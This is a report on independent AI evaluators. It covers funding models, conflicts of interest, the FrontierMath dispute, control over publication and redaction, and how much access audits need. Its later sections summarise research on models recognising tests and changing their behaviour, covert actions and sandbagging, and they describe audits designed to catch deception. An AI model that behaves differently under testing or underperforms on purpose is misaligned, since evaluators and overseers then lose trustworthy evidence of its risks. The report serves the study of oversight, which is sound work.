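Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs a viable business model. Evaluators have tried several business models so far.

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It does not accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. But in an earlier appeal, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. She also wrote that METR needs so much money because it competes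 for researchers with the developers, where pay has been rising steeply.

METR's policy is to mitigate conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant report. These conflicts can be personal as well as financial. NPR reported that METR worked out of a shared research centre that also hosted some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Funding rules can do little about these ties. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

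Apollo Research takes the opposite approach and generally asks clients for the market value of its work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair pay. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it bars staff from evaluating developers in which they have a financial interest. These rules are sensible, but very few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that depends on their fees can't easily afford to lose one as a client.

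SecureBio is somewhere in between. It asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and accepts no payment for other assessments. Because it doesn't charge a profit margin, it has less to gain from each extra assessment. But the costs it recovers may include the salaries of people who would need other work if the assessments stopped.

Commercial firms have customers and investors to satisfy. Vals AI, which calls itself "the independent evaluator of artificial intelligence", tests how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. It raised $40 million in August 2026 in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Sacra's *Vals AI*. Investors' money can free a firm from depending on any one developer's fees, but investors will eventually want a return. Readers should also know whether those investors own shares in the developers the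 firm ranks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* describes what is probably the worst arrangement, in which a company sells training data to a developer and also evaluates that developer's models. Such a company has a reason to design tests that its client will do well on.

Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, which raises a similar problem. Stanciuc (2026) reported the arrangement in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, along with Anthropic's statement that pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's criteria, an independent evaluator can't hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture is unlikely to depend on one client. However, Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools, and NPR found that neither company's press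 release addressed the potential conflict. Koivula and Tlaie give the standard warning from accountancy, the case of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. It earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and looked the other way when signs of fraud appeared. Nothing suggests that Accenture has done the same, but it also has other business with Anthropic that it could lose.

Governments can also fund evaluators. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four ways to develop evaluations: a government does the work itself, works with contractors, gives grants to third parties, or leaves it to the AI companies. Evaluators with public funding don't have to please a developer for income, though a new minister can cut their funding as easily as a donor can. Public funding doesn't provide access to models, so where no law compels a developer to share an unreleased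 model, a government institute also has to ask for access.

Koivula and Tlaie want the largest developers to pay into a common fund instead. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for a top company. They compare this with the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500 index. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and an independent nonprofit would run it with input from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to rotate off a company after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

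This is the best of the funding proposals because no single developer could end an evaluator's income by choosing someone else. But unless a law requires the contributions, the industry as a whole can stop paying, and the proposal would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, start the fund. The proposal also doesn't secure evaluators' access. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that assessors need enough access and want sanctions for companies that retaliate, but a fund can't impose sanctions on a company that is free to leave.

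### FrontierMath

A dispute over the FrontierMath benchmark shows that a developer can gain from funding a benchmark even without influencing any scores. Epoch AI built FrontierMath from new, unpublished problems so that models couldn't have seen them in training. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support. Earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

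*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI apologised and published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see them and their solutions, except for a planned holdout set (problems kept back for independent testing). Epoch was free to test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems and answers to anyone else.

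Epoch had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before launching the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract only partly explains why Epoch didn't disclose more. Epoch acknowledged that it could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying but had told only some of them.

The public exchanges contain no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch not to, and Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. However, a developer can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. Commenters on the post pointed out that a company with the questions and answers can test many experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. OpenAI's competitors couldn't do this with FrontierMath.

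Epoch promised that future contributors would know about industry funding and data access before they took part, and that it would publish such agreements without being asked. The benchmark's current page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch also lists its larger contracts, which show that OpenAI was still a client in 2026, and discloses that it invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

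The other change was that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions for 50 holdout problems. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that Epoch's lead mathematician had spoken of testing the model on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, which was no longer possible if OpenAI owned the questions. His objection has merit, since a company with the questions could pay mathematicians to solve them. Still, unlike a disclosure on a web page, withholding the solutions makes misuse slower and more expensive.

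In June 2026 Epoch released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. There is no sign that OpenAI's funding caused the errors, but the restrictions on sharing the problems probably made the errors harder for outside mathematicians to find.

### Dependence on other people's infrastructure

An evaluator with enough money can still depend on others to run its tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examine this with a framework called PAAI, after its four dimensions:

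- **Power** is control over the evaluation. Adan and colleagues divide it into design authority (deciding what to test and how to score it) and infrastructure authority (controlling the computing, data, funding and model access).
- **Access** covers the terms on which an evaluator can use the infrastructure, such as how long it lasts and whether the provider restricts publication.
- **Adequacy** is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough for its purpose and suits the place it claims to describe.
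- **Independence** is whether the evaluator can choose its targets, run and repeat its tests, publish, and keep going without a provider's approval.

They selected twelve African evaluation projects from more than 200 candidate sources, covering November 2022 to December 2025, and applied the framework to them. Three researchers independently coded every project using public documents, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Four of the projects don't allow a full comparison: two gave no African author a role in design or analysis, and two reviewed existing work without running any models. The results for the other eight follow.

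| Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Projects | African participants' independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| External | External | International multilingual safety test | None |
| Shared | External | Kenya's part in an international test of AI agents | Minimal |
| African-led | External | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| African-led | Partly African-led | Lelapa's InkubaLM | Partial |
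| African-led | African-led | Sunbird, SAfriSenti | High |

Uhura, a benchmark for African languages designed by an African research community, tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' commercial interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI. This access didn't allow the researchers to look inside the models or guarantee that they could repeat the test later. IrokoBench had to combine credits from five short-term sources. Small studies can be independent at quite low cost. Sunbird controlled its own study with a philanthropic grant and about 20 hours of processor time, and SAfriSenti used mainly university hardware and had no external funding.

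Adan and colleagues' main finding is that control over a test's design, without control over the infrastructure, never gave more than partial independence. They concede that this result follows partly from their definitions. They defined "partial" as controlling design and publication while relying on infrastructure that somebody else can withdraw, so a project in that position could hardly have scored "high". They also concede that twelve cases can't establish a statistical result. They count philanthropic grants as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, which is reasonable for a single project but leaves out the pressure on an evaluator that hopes for a second grant.

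Their analysis of joint tests depends less on these definitions. The researchers recorded every member's documented role in three joint testing exercises that the international network of government AI institutes carried out between November 2024 and July 2025. In all three, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Several wealthy members did not both design and run the tests, which suggests that a lack of resources is not the only cause of the pattern in the African projects. Canada, for example, had no documented part in running models in any of the exercises, and neither did Kenya.

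Kenya's role in design did grow. In the second exercise, it annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the third, it created new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but according to the reports, a lead institute ran these tasks and supplied the scoring tools. Automated scoring in that exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice scoring errors in Kiswahili had little control over the tool that made them. The documents can't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or had no alternative, and they may not mention every role.

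Adan and colleagues plan to apply PAAI to evaluators in rich countries but haven't yet. METR's tests of unreleased models would probably rate as "partial". METR designs the tests and has its own income, but the developer owns the model and decides how long METR can use it. To reduce such dependence, Adan and colleagues recommend written, renewable access agreements that last several years. They also want participants in joint tests to run models themselves and keep the tools they helped build.

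### Does disclosure cure a conflict of interest?

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. After Epoch named OpenAI as its funder, mathematicians could decide whether to contribute again, but OpenAI still owned the math problems.

Similarly, an Enron investor who knew about Andersen's consulting fees could have trusted the audit less but would not have had a better one to read. Readers who discount METR's report on an unreleased model because METR relies on the developer for access may also have no alternative from an evaluator with equal access and fewer ties. The research that Koivula and Tlaie mention is about how incentives affect auditors, so it doesn't directly test whether disclosure reduces that effect. But financial auditing doesn't rely on disclosure alone. The UK, for instance, requires listed companies to change auditors after a set period, which limits the length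 of the relationship.

Disclosing a conflict can still lead to fixing it. Epoch changed its terms for contributors after an embarrassing public argument that could not have happened if the funding had stayed secret. Disclosure also works reasonably well for small conflicts, such as a former colleague on the other side, because readers can judge how much the tie matters. For a direct financial interest, Apollo's rule of taking the person off the evaluation is better. If an evaluator depends on a developer's fees, somebody else should choose and pay the evaluator, as the pooled fund would. None of these remedies stops a developer from withholding its next model, and an evaluator that fears this is no freer to publish bad news after disclosing the fear.

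## Who decides what an evaluator may publish

An evaluator that fears losing access may soften a report without being asked. Its contract can also give the developer power over what the evaluator publishes. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish.

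The companies' replies to Reuters show how broadly these phrases can be interpreted. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve full reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

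### Five forms of control

A developer can hold any of these rights over a report, listed here from strongest to weakest:

1. A veto lets the developer stop the whole report, for any reason.
2. Approval of the text means that the evaluator needs the developer's consent to the wording, so the developer can ask for changes to the conclusions, tone or emphasis first.
3. Redaction of any non-public information lets the developer remove whatever the evaluator learned in confidence, but not the evaluator's opinions or anything it found in public sources.
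4. Redaction within fixed categories lets the developer remove only the kinds of information that the contract lists, such as customer data.
5. A right to comment lets the developer read a draft and point out errors, and the evaluator decides what to do about them.

The top two overlap in practice. A developer that can refuse approval indefinitely has a veto, and one with a veto can get sentences changed by hinting at using it. An approval requirement at least comes with an expectation that some version of the report will appear. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that Anthropic requires evaluators in the lowest of its three access tiers to get its approval.

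A developer can substantially change how a report reads without changing its conclusions. According to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters story, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public information, while the researchers maintained that the main conclusions stood. They may well be right, but many people will take more from an incident report's tone than from its conclusions.

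A developer loses the most control over publication when it can only redact a report, not approve it. Its redactions may weaken the published evidence for a bad verdict, but it can't remove the verdict itself unless the contract also treats verdicts based on confidential facts as confidential, as METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol did. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. How much control such a clause gives the company depends on what counts as confidential. Defining fixed categories of confidential information leaves less room for dispute. For example, METR's later agreement to work inside Anthropic limits redactions to areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

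### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, was a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.

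METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report on all four. The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and described this as notice, not a request for approval. It then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information the companies offered. Companies had previously required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for approval, so it was a real improvement that four of the largest developers accepted these terms at once.

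The companies kept the right to remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it stated at the start of the report that no other redacted information was important to those conclusions. But METR also said the companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its key claims, and it didn't mark where. When a passage has little detail, readers can't tell whether METR knew little about the subject or a company had removed the best example.

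METR also held back on its own initiative. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. METR said that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this had affected its decisions.

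METR's rule of cutting claims that are both poorly supported and irrelevant is hard to object to as stated, since any careful editor would do the same. But an evaluator that needs a company's goodwill has a reason to judge unflattering claims as less well supported than flattering ones, and a better contract wouldn't prevent this. METR deserves credit for admitting that it leaves claims out, since nobody outside could have discovered the omissions.

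The most serious weakness was that METR let companies withdraw without the public learning that they had taken part. A company could do this for any reason until it approved the release of some of its non-public information. METR had prepared the private reports by then, so a company could find out what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay.

### What a silent exit does to the findings

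The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 companies agree to an assessment, and that the evaluator would reach a bad finding about 30 of them. Half of those 30 withdraw without the public knowing. The evaluator publishes findings on the remaining 85 companies, of which 15, or about 18%, are bad. Every published finding is accurate and unedited, but readers will think that bad findings are much rarer than the true rate of 30%.

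In general, if a share *p* of companies would get a bad finding and a share *w* of those withdraw, bad findings make up *p*(1 − *w*) / (1 − *pw*) of the published findings. If *p* is still 30% and nine in ten of the companies with bad findings withdraw, that share falls to about 4%.

With only a few participants, the more likely result is that no bad finding appears at all. If four companies each have an independent 30% chance of a bad finding and none can leave, there is a 24% chance that the public sees no bad finding. If half of the companies with bad findings leave silently, that chance rises to 52%. The absence of published bad findings is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

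Now suppose the evaluator publishes the names of all 100 companies before it starts, and 7 of the 70 companies with good findings also drop out for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of staff. Readers see 78 findings, 15 of them bad, and 22 names with no finding. They can work out that the true share of bad findings is between 15% (if all the missing ones were good) and 37% (if all were bad). Without the list, they would see only that 15 of 78 findings, or 19%, were bad, and they wouldn't know that any were missing.

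Naming the participants also changes what people can infer from a withdrawal. In this example, 15 of the 22 missing findings would have been bad, so a reader who sees that a finding is missing should put the chance that it was bad at 68%, well above the 30% for companies in general. Companies can work this out too, and since withdrawing no longer hides a bad finding very well, fewer of them have a reason to do it. If only 3 of the 30 companies with bad findings withdrew, and no other companies did, 28% of the published findings would be bad, which is close to the true 30%.

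This remedy could discourage companies from joining. A company that expects a bad finding can refuse before anyone publishes a list, and some companies with little to hide may also refuse because they don't want to commit themselves in public. METR offered the silent exit to help keep good relations with the companies, and without it the pilot might have had fewer participants. That seems a defensible compromise for a first attempt, and METR itself wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

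The trade gets worse when the exercise is repeated. METR tentatively planned a similar one for late 2026, and the pilot's four participants are now publicly known. If one of them is missing next time, people will notice, even if METR can't explain why, though a new participant could still withdraw without the public knowing.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic had more formal power over METR's reviews of its risk reports than the four companies had over the Frontier Risk Report, but METR could tell readers more about how Anthropic used that power.

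METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's report went through a publication review under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had the same kind of informal understanding with Anthropic as it later had with OpenAI over GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic made no changes to the review. An earlier version listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists far fewer because Anthropic had since fixed many of them in its report. This improved the report, but readers who wanted to know how well Anthropic reasons without help could see only the problems that remained after two months of outside criticism. Anthropic published the review alongside its report and wrote that it largely agreed with the review but did not endorse every concern.

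In March 2026, METR published two reviews of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version it received in February and one of the revised version. It also listed the two significant and six minor issues it dropped after the revision. Readers could now see both the original weaknesses and the corrections, which solved the problem with the earlier review.

Anthropic held a general veto over this review and a right to redact it. It also allowed METR to say publicly, at any time during the review, that it was under way. For a single company, this has the same effect as naming the participants in advance, because if METR announced a review and none appeared, readers would know that something had happened. The permission helps only if the evaluator uses it before a dispute arises.

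Anthropic didn't use the veto, but METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in scale and training. METR disclosed the change and stated that none of its major conclusions relied on the removed information.

The May 2026 review was a harder test, because METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's main objection in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. One question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.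 If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

Five employees had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review, then removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It published both versions and recommended the original, which describes the report as Anthropic had written it.

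METR did agree that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from elsewhere, including its own evaluations and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating research in any risky field. Anthropic again didn't use its veto, and this time it made no redactions.

This is decent evidence that a company with a veto will sometimes allow an embarrassing review to be published. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if METR concluded that a model was dangerous, because none of the three reviews reached that conclusion. METR wants future agreements to limit publication review to redactions.

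### The developers' case for redaction

Developers worry that evaluators' findings could reveal trade secrets. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. For instance, a description of how a company trained a model could help a competitor copy the method and help an auditor judge whether the training encouraged deception. No contract can remove this overlap, so even honest evaluators and developers will argue about redactions.

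A ban on redaction could easily backfire, because developers would protect their secrets by withholding them from evaluators. Evaluators would be free to publish everything they learned, but they would have much less information to work with.

Anthropic has further argued that redaction can reduce risk. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because it used AI in its own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the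 details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR was worried about.

The roadmap argument is serious, because anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly should be reluctant to publish instructions for speeding it up. But the commercial and safety reasons justify removing the same passages, so outsiders can't tell which reason decided the matter. Outsiders also can't judge how useful the roadmap would have been, but the evaluators who read the material can, which is a good reason to ask them to publicly give their opinion of the redactions.

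Neither argument supports giving the developer a veto or a right to approve the text. The developer can protect a secret by removing the sentence that contains it, without controlling the evaluator's tone or verdict. It would need that control only to avoid embarrassment.

### Does the redaction change the conclusion?

METR has publicly given this kind of opinion on Anthropic's redactions. In the October 2025 and March 2026 reviews, it asked what kind of information Anthropic had removed from its risk report, whether the stated reasons were good, and whether the company had reasonably balanced its own interests against the public's. It also asked whether any of the redacted content was material, meaning that it affected METR's disagreements with the report.

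In 2025, METR found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. The only material ones concerned the increase in effective computing power used for Claude Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted information, and the final report included a description. Readers still couldn't see the figures, but they knew that they existed and that METR had relied on them.

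In 2026, METR reviewed five redactions and had two minor complaints. It thought that Anthropic should have cited operational security as well as public safety as a reason for one redaction, and that Anthropic could have published part of one hidden passage with little downside. These complaints show that someone outside the company had compared the hidden text with the reasons given for hiding it.

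This kind of check covers only what a developer deletes from a document, not what it never included. METR did not assess in either of its 2026 reviews whether Anthropic was right to leave out information that it had shared privately. The report METR reviewed in May had no redactions, yet the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. A developer could therefore get a clean opinion on its redactions by leaving information out of the original document.

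Statements about materiality also differ in how much trust they require from readers. When METR stated in the Frontier Risk Report that almost nothing important was missing, readers had to trust it on that point but could judge most of the argument for themselves. The November 2026 assessment of Anthropic required much more trust. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR acknowledged the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

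Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, which had several plausible readings. Redaction does the most damage when evidence is ambiguous, because other experts might have interpreted it differently. The redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

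Outsiders can see some evidence for the doubling. On an index of benchmarks that Anthropic uses, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also estimated, with great uncertainty, that about 80% of the speed-up came from the use of AI. McCandlish said the redactions covered what exactly was driving the speed-up, so outsiders are probably least able to check this second estimate, which matters more for predicting whether the acceleration will continue.

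## How much access, data and computing an audit needs

The right to publish does little for an evaluator that couldn't test the model properly. Evaluators often ask for deeper access and developers often resist, largely for fear of leaking trade secrets. For years the two sides argued with few measurements of how much a given piece of access improves an audit. An experiment from November 2026 provides some, and the results differ widely between kinds of audit.

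### The argument over black-box access

As of January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had relied mainly on black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than this. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). They also can't examine the model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

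White-box access makes the search more targeted. An auditor with a model's gradients can calculate which small changes to an input would move the output most towards a harmful answer, and then make those changes. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can check whether a little extra training brings back a dangerous skill that safety training had only hidden. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, documents and internal test results, which help them decide where to look. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which stands to gain from deeper access, but the technical argument holds whatever their motives, because auditors can't calculate gradients through a chat interface.

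While lobbying the EU over its AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated. It has some merit for source code, which reveals fairly little about what a trained network will do, but it doesn't apply to weights and activations.

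Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, made a more careful case for black-box testing. They argued that auditors need it as a minimum because it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit. It also works for any type of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. They did not claim it is always enough, and they left open when auditors need more, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

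Cen and Alur also wrote, though, that the results of black-box audits are sure to match how the system would behave in practice. That premise is reasonable for a program that scores loan applications, but much less safe for newer models that can recognise a test and could behave differently during it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives this as the main reason to grant outside evaluators more than black-box access. Apollo wrote the post with AVERI, the organisation of Miles Brundage, who is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

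The best evidence comes from a joint project in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which the model speculated that it was being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who could observe the model but not edit its reasoning would have recorded only the 13.2%, little more than half the rate with the passages removed.

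A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Anthropic analysed the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of this unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that appeared in the reasoning. Using another technique, which translates activations into ordinary language, Anthropic found such signs in 16% of cases where the model had never mentioned a test.

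Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need, at a minimum, the model's raw chain of thought and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, versions with fewer safeguards, and all relevant tools. It also asks for steering, which means adjusting a model's activations while it runs, so that evaluators can make the model treat the test as real use. Finally, it asks that outside testers get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that outside testers don't need it.

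Apollo wants evaluators to assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness always materially affects black-box results. The evidence in its post supports a narrower conclusion. The o3 experiment required permission to edit written reasoning, which goes beyond black-box access, but it didn't involve activations. Anthropic's figures on unwritten awareness don't measure how often the awareness changed what the model did. When Anthropic suppressed the relevant activations in two models, it found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour, which is suggestive but vague.

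Parity is the hardest of these requests for a developer to refuse. If a developer thinks steering makes its own safety tests more trustworthy, it can hardly claim that an outsider's test without steering is an independent check of equal quality. The developer has also already built the steering tool.

### Two scales

Two groups published graded scales in January 2026, so that evaluators and developers could be more exact than "limited access" or "deep access". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, grade what the developer hands over. They treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate matters, and combine them into three levels:

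- At AL1, evaluators have black-box access to several versions of the model, including one without training to refuse harmful requests. They can read the raw chain of thought and switch off safety filters. They also receive a description of the safeguards and the developer's assertions about its own tests. They can find obvious dangers and give basic assurance, which may be enough for a minor update.
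- AL2 adds output probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, the responses of the safety filters, and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests. Evaluators can estimate more reliably the most that the model can do, and can target their attacks on its safeguards. This level suits a model with a large jump in capability.
- AL3 adds full access to activations, gradients and filters, a breakdown of the training data, and complete internal test reports. Evaluators can search for hidden abilities and for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test), and can check the developer's published results against the originals. This level suits a model whose release depends on the outcome.

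The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and names three standards that could qualify. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods, though they acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. In January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI's later agreement with Goodfire, which analyses the company's models during training, suggests that this is changing. Apollo wants access to activations as a minimum, but this scale includes it only at AL3.

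A modest addition to an auditor's access, such as the model's output probabilities, can help. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a dangerous answer to a yes-or-no question. A tester who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing that answer. With the output probabilities, the tester can see the 1 in 1,000 figure after asking once.

Access labels are less exact than lists of what an evaluator can access, because researchers define the labels differently. Charnock and colleagues classify access to logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its output probabilities, as grey-box, while Brundage and colleagues list logits alongside black-box access at their lowest level of assurance. Fine-tuning is grey-box for Charnock and colleagues but white-box for Casper and colleagues. An evaluator that reports only "grey-box access" therefore tells readers little about what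 it could access.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how confident an auditor can be. The levels range from a quick check of one system to permanent inspection of a whole company.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Standard tests and the documents show no glaring problem with this system | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any concealment |
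| 2, moderate | Months at least, grey-box access, safety records, interviews across departments | Direct evidence, including repeats of some internal tests, supports the company's account of the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | The company's claims are very likely true, and it has hidden no major training run | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, compromised hardware |
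| 4, very high | Continuous work by several independent teams, with unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even on the assumption that it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor at the first level takes the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, it gathers its own evidence but still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it. Only the third and fourth levels are meant to catch deception, and Brundage and colleagues compare the fourth to verifying arms control treaties. They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

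The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit, $1 million or more for a second-level audit, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels, but these estimates are very uncertain. These costs are more likely to be a problem for an evaluator that relies on donations than for a frontier developer, for which they are small.

A high level on one scale does not guarantee a high level on the other. A developer could give an evaluator the full AL3 package for one model, but the audit would still offer only limited assurance about the company if the evaluator had to rely on the developer's own statements about every other model. Both scales also rest on expert judgement informed by published reports, earlier research and practice in other industries, not on measurements of how many more faults an auditor finds at each step.

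### An experiment with artificial audits

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) addressed the question that Cen's earlier paper left open. They built artificial audits for which they knew the right answer, then varied the resources available to the auditor.

A small neural network, called a probe, stands in for the auditor. It receives whatever an auditor would see and produces a verdict, after training on examples with known answers. Goyal and colleagues varied three resources:

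- access (ℓ), which starts with the model's output alone, then adds the scores or probabilities behind the output, and then the model's hidden layers one at a time;
- data (*n*), the number of queries or transcripts;
- computing (*p*), the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a network's input and its output. The experiment revealed them to the auditor in reverse order, starting with the last one the model computed.

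The researchers trained 64 probes for every combination (ℓ, *n*, *p*), each with different random choices. They then drew lines through combinations that scored equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a line runs from much access and little data to little access and much data, an auditor can trade one resource for the other. If it runs parallel to the data axis, more data doesn't help. The scores are lower bounds, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

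### Why fairness audits need data

The first task was to measure a fairness gap. The researchers used demographic parity, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

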